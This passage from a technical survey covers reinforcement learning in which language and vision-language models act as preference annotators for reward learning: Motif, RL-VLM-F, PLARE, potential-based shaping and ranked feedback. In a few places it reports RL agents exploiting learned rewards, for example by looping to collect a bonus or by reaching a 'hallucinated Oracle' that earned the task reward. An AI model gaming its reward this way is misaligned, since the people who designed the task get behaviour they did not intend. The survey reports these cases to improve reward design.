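In one experiment, the annotator compared two sequences of observations instead of two single ones, with a prompt that steered it away from repetitive sequences. It can't tell from a single message that the agent is repeating itself. An agent trained on these preferences did about as well as one with the counting rule.

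This worked only when the annotator labelled the agent's recent experience during training and the reward depended on more than the current observation. When the labels came from a fixed dataset, performance collapsed, probably because the agent's behaviour kept changing and the labels no longer covered it. Performance was equally poor when the reward depended only on the current observation. Motif's fixed dataset was good enough with the counting rule, so fresh labels seem to matter much more without that rule.

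### When the language model doesn't know the environment

All these methods depend on the language model's prior knowledge. Klissarov and colleagues tested what happens when that knowledge is wrong by changing the colour code in Wordle, where colours show which letters of a guess are right. They called the new game Eldrow.

The learned reward correlated almost perfectly with the value function of a near-optimal player in ordinary Wordle, but very poorly in Eldrow. The model's perplexity on a description of the rules was 6.97 for Eldrow and 5.06 for Wordle. Because the difference was small, the researchers tried the simplest remedy, which was to add hints about the new colours to the prompt. This restored the correlation to the level seen in ordinary Wordle.

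A hint was not enough to fix PaliGemma's trouble with the sweeping task, but further training on about 100 captioned images raised the agent's success rate considerably. Klissarov and colleagues checked whether this training damaged the model's general abilities by running standard tests of reasoning about images. The model's scores fell only slightly, and on one test, AI2D, they improved.

For comparison, they trained PaliGemma to control the robot arm directly by imitating expert actions. This could improve control, but whenever it did so significantly, the model lost earlier knowledge. They think training the model to act can be the better choice if only performance on one task matters. Training it to judge makes more sense when the model must stay useful for other things.

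### Comparing images directly

Klissarov and colleagues expected that better models for images could one day remove the need for captions. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea. Its annotator receives two images from the agent's experience and a one-sentence description of the goal.

They give two reasons for dropping captions. Some states, such as the exact shape of a half-folded cloth, are very hard to put into words. A program that writes captions also usually needs the true positions of objects, which a simulator can supply but a camera can't.

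The model labels each pair in two stages. It first describes how well each image achieves the goal and compares them. A second prompt repeats the question with this analysis and asks for a label, where −1 means no discernible difference and the pair is discarded. The method collects new images as the agent practises, trains the reward model on the new labels, and recalculates the rewards of all the agent's past experience. When Wang and colleagues asked for the label in a single step, the success rate fell on three of the four tasks they tried.

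The researchers tested the method with five seeds on seven tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, the three MetaWorld tasks, folding a cloth, straightening a rope and moving a glass of water without spilling it. Google's Gemini-Pro was the annotator for every task except folding the cloth, where it did poorly and they used GPT-4V instead. On every task but that one, agents trained on the annotator's labels did at least as well as agents trained on correct labels, which the researchers computed from each environment's own reward.

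On the sweeping task, agents trained on the annotator's labels did better than agents trained on labels from the hand-written reward. Wang and colleagues suspect that the reward is the cause, because it gives credit for grasping the cube even though the robot only has to push it into the hole. The text goal mentioned only the distance between the cube and the hole, so the annotator's disagreement with the hand-written reward may have helped.

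They also asked the same models to rate each image from 0 to 1. Preferences did better on all seven tasks. On the drawer task, the reward learned from ratings stayed at zero, probably because the model rated most images 0. A slightly open drawer is still far from the goal, so 0 is an understandable rating, but it gives the agent no reason to keep pulling. Comparing that image with one of a closed drawer would show the progress.

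The difference between the tasks may explain why comparisons helped here but not in ONI. Many NetHack messages describe distinct events, such as a monster's death, and a yes-or-no label captures most of what matters about them. Progress in moving an object is gradual, so its intermediate stages can only be judged relative to each other.

### What images gain and what they cost

An image can show many details that a short caption omits. An annotator given an image of the whole NetHack screen could in principle distinguish a hero with 2 hit points from one at full health. But the annotator has to find the relevant details itself, and it can misread them.

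Wang and colleagues checked the labels against the true progress in each image and sorted the pairs into ten groups by the difference in progress. The annotator gave more correct labels than wrong ones on every task. As the difference grew, it generally made fewer errors and gave fewer "no preference" answers. The learned reward was noisy, with many small dips even during an expert's successful attempt. On two of the three tasks they plotted, the reward was still highest when the task was most complete.

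For the MetaWorld tasks, Wang and colleagues had the simulator make the robot transparent in the images so that the annotator could focus on the object. They point out that software could edit the robot out of real camera images, but that adds another step that can go wrong. The agents still learned from the simulator's measurements, so only the reward did not depend on them.

A single image also doesn't show change. A still picture of a tilted pole doesn't show whether it is falling or swinging back upright, whereas a short caption like "You kill the newt!" reports what just happened. Using several images would help if models could interpret them well. In July 2026, *VLM-AR3L* still used single images because reasoning over several images or video was less reliable in complex scenes.

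*Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback without Reward Modeling* (2025) describes PLARE, a method that trains the agent's policy directly on image preferences. When checked against the correct labels, 20 to 30 per cent of the preference labels were wrong. If these errors were random flips, ranking two close observations as reliably as with correct labels would take roughly three to six times as many labels. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, reduced the effect of these errors, but the best amount depended on the task.

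PLARE also directly tested leaving out pairs that the annotator called equal, which consistently improved performance. This supports discarding such pairs when the annotator works from images, where "equal" may often mean that it couldn't detect a difference. The result may not apply to Motif, which fits a reward model first and whose equal pairs include many blank or uninformative messages.

### Later uses of image preferences

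*Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (2024) takes its images from an existing dataset rather than from an agent that is still practising. The annotator compares random pairs of these images, and the agent then learns from the same dataset with the resulting rewards. Labelling before training is closer to what Motif does, and it suits real robots, for which trial and error is slow and can cause damage.

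Another way to use the labels is to reward improvement instead of the state itself. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* takes this approach. In potential-based shaping, a function Φ assigns each state a value called its potential, and the agent receives a bonus of

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

on top of the task reward, where γ is the discount factor. Suppose γ is 1, a closed drawer has a potential of 0 and an open one has a potential of 2. Opening the drawer earns 2 and closing it costs 2, so an agent that keeps opening and closing it gains nothing. Motif needs its counting rule to prevent that kind of loop.

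A bonus of this form is known to leave the best policy for the task reward unchanged, so errors in the preferences can slow learning but can't make a bad policy optimal. Such a bonus wouldn't have stopped the agent from hallucinating the Oracle, because the hallucination earned the task reward.

The number of items in a query can change too. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), the model ranks a whole group of images, and the reward model learns from the complete ranking. It uses the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to more than two items by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The probability of ranking a first, b second and c third is

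P(a ≻ b ≻ c) = exp r(a) / [exp r(a) + exp r(b) + exp r(c)] × exp r(b) / [exp r(b) + exp r(c)]

If a, b and c have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of choosing a from all three is 0.67 and the probability of then choosing b over c is 0.73, so the predicted probability of the whole ranking is about 0.49.

Ranking four images labels all six pairs in one query, and the labels can't form a cycle. The six labels aren't independent, however, so if the model misreads one image, three of them may be wrong. Ranking also requires the model to interpret several images together, an ability that *VLM-AR3L* avoids relying on.
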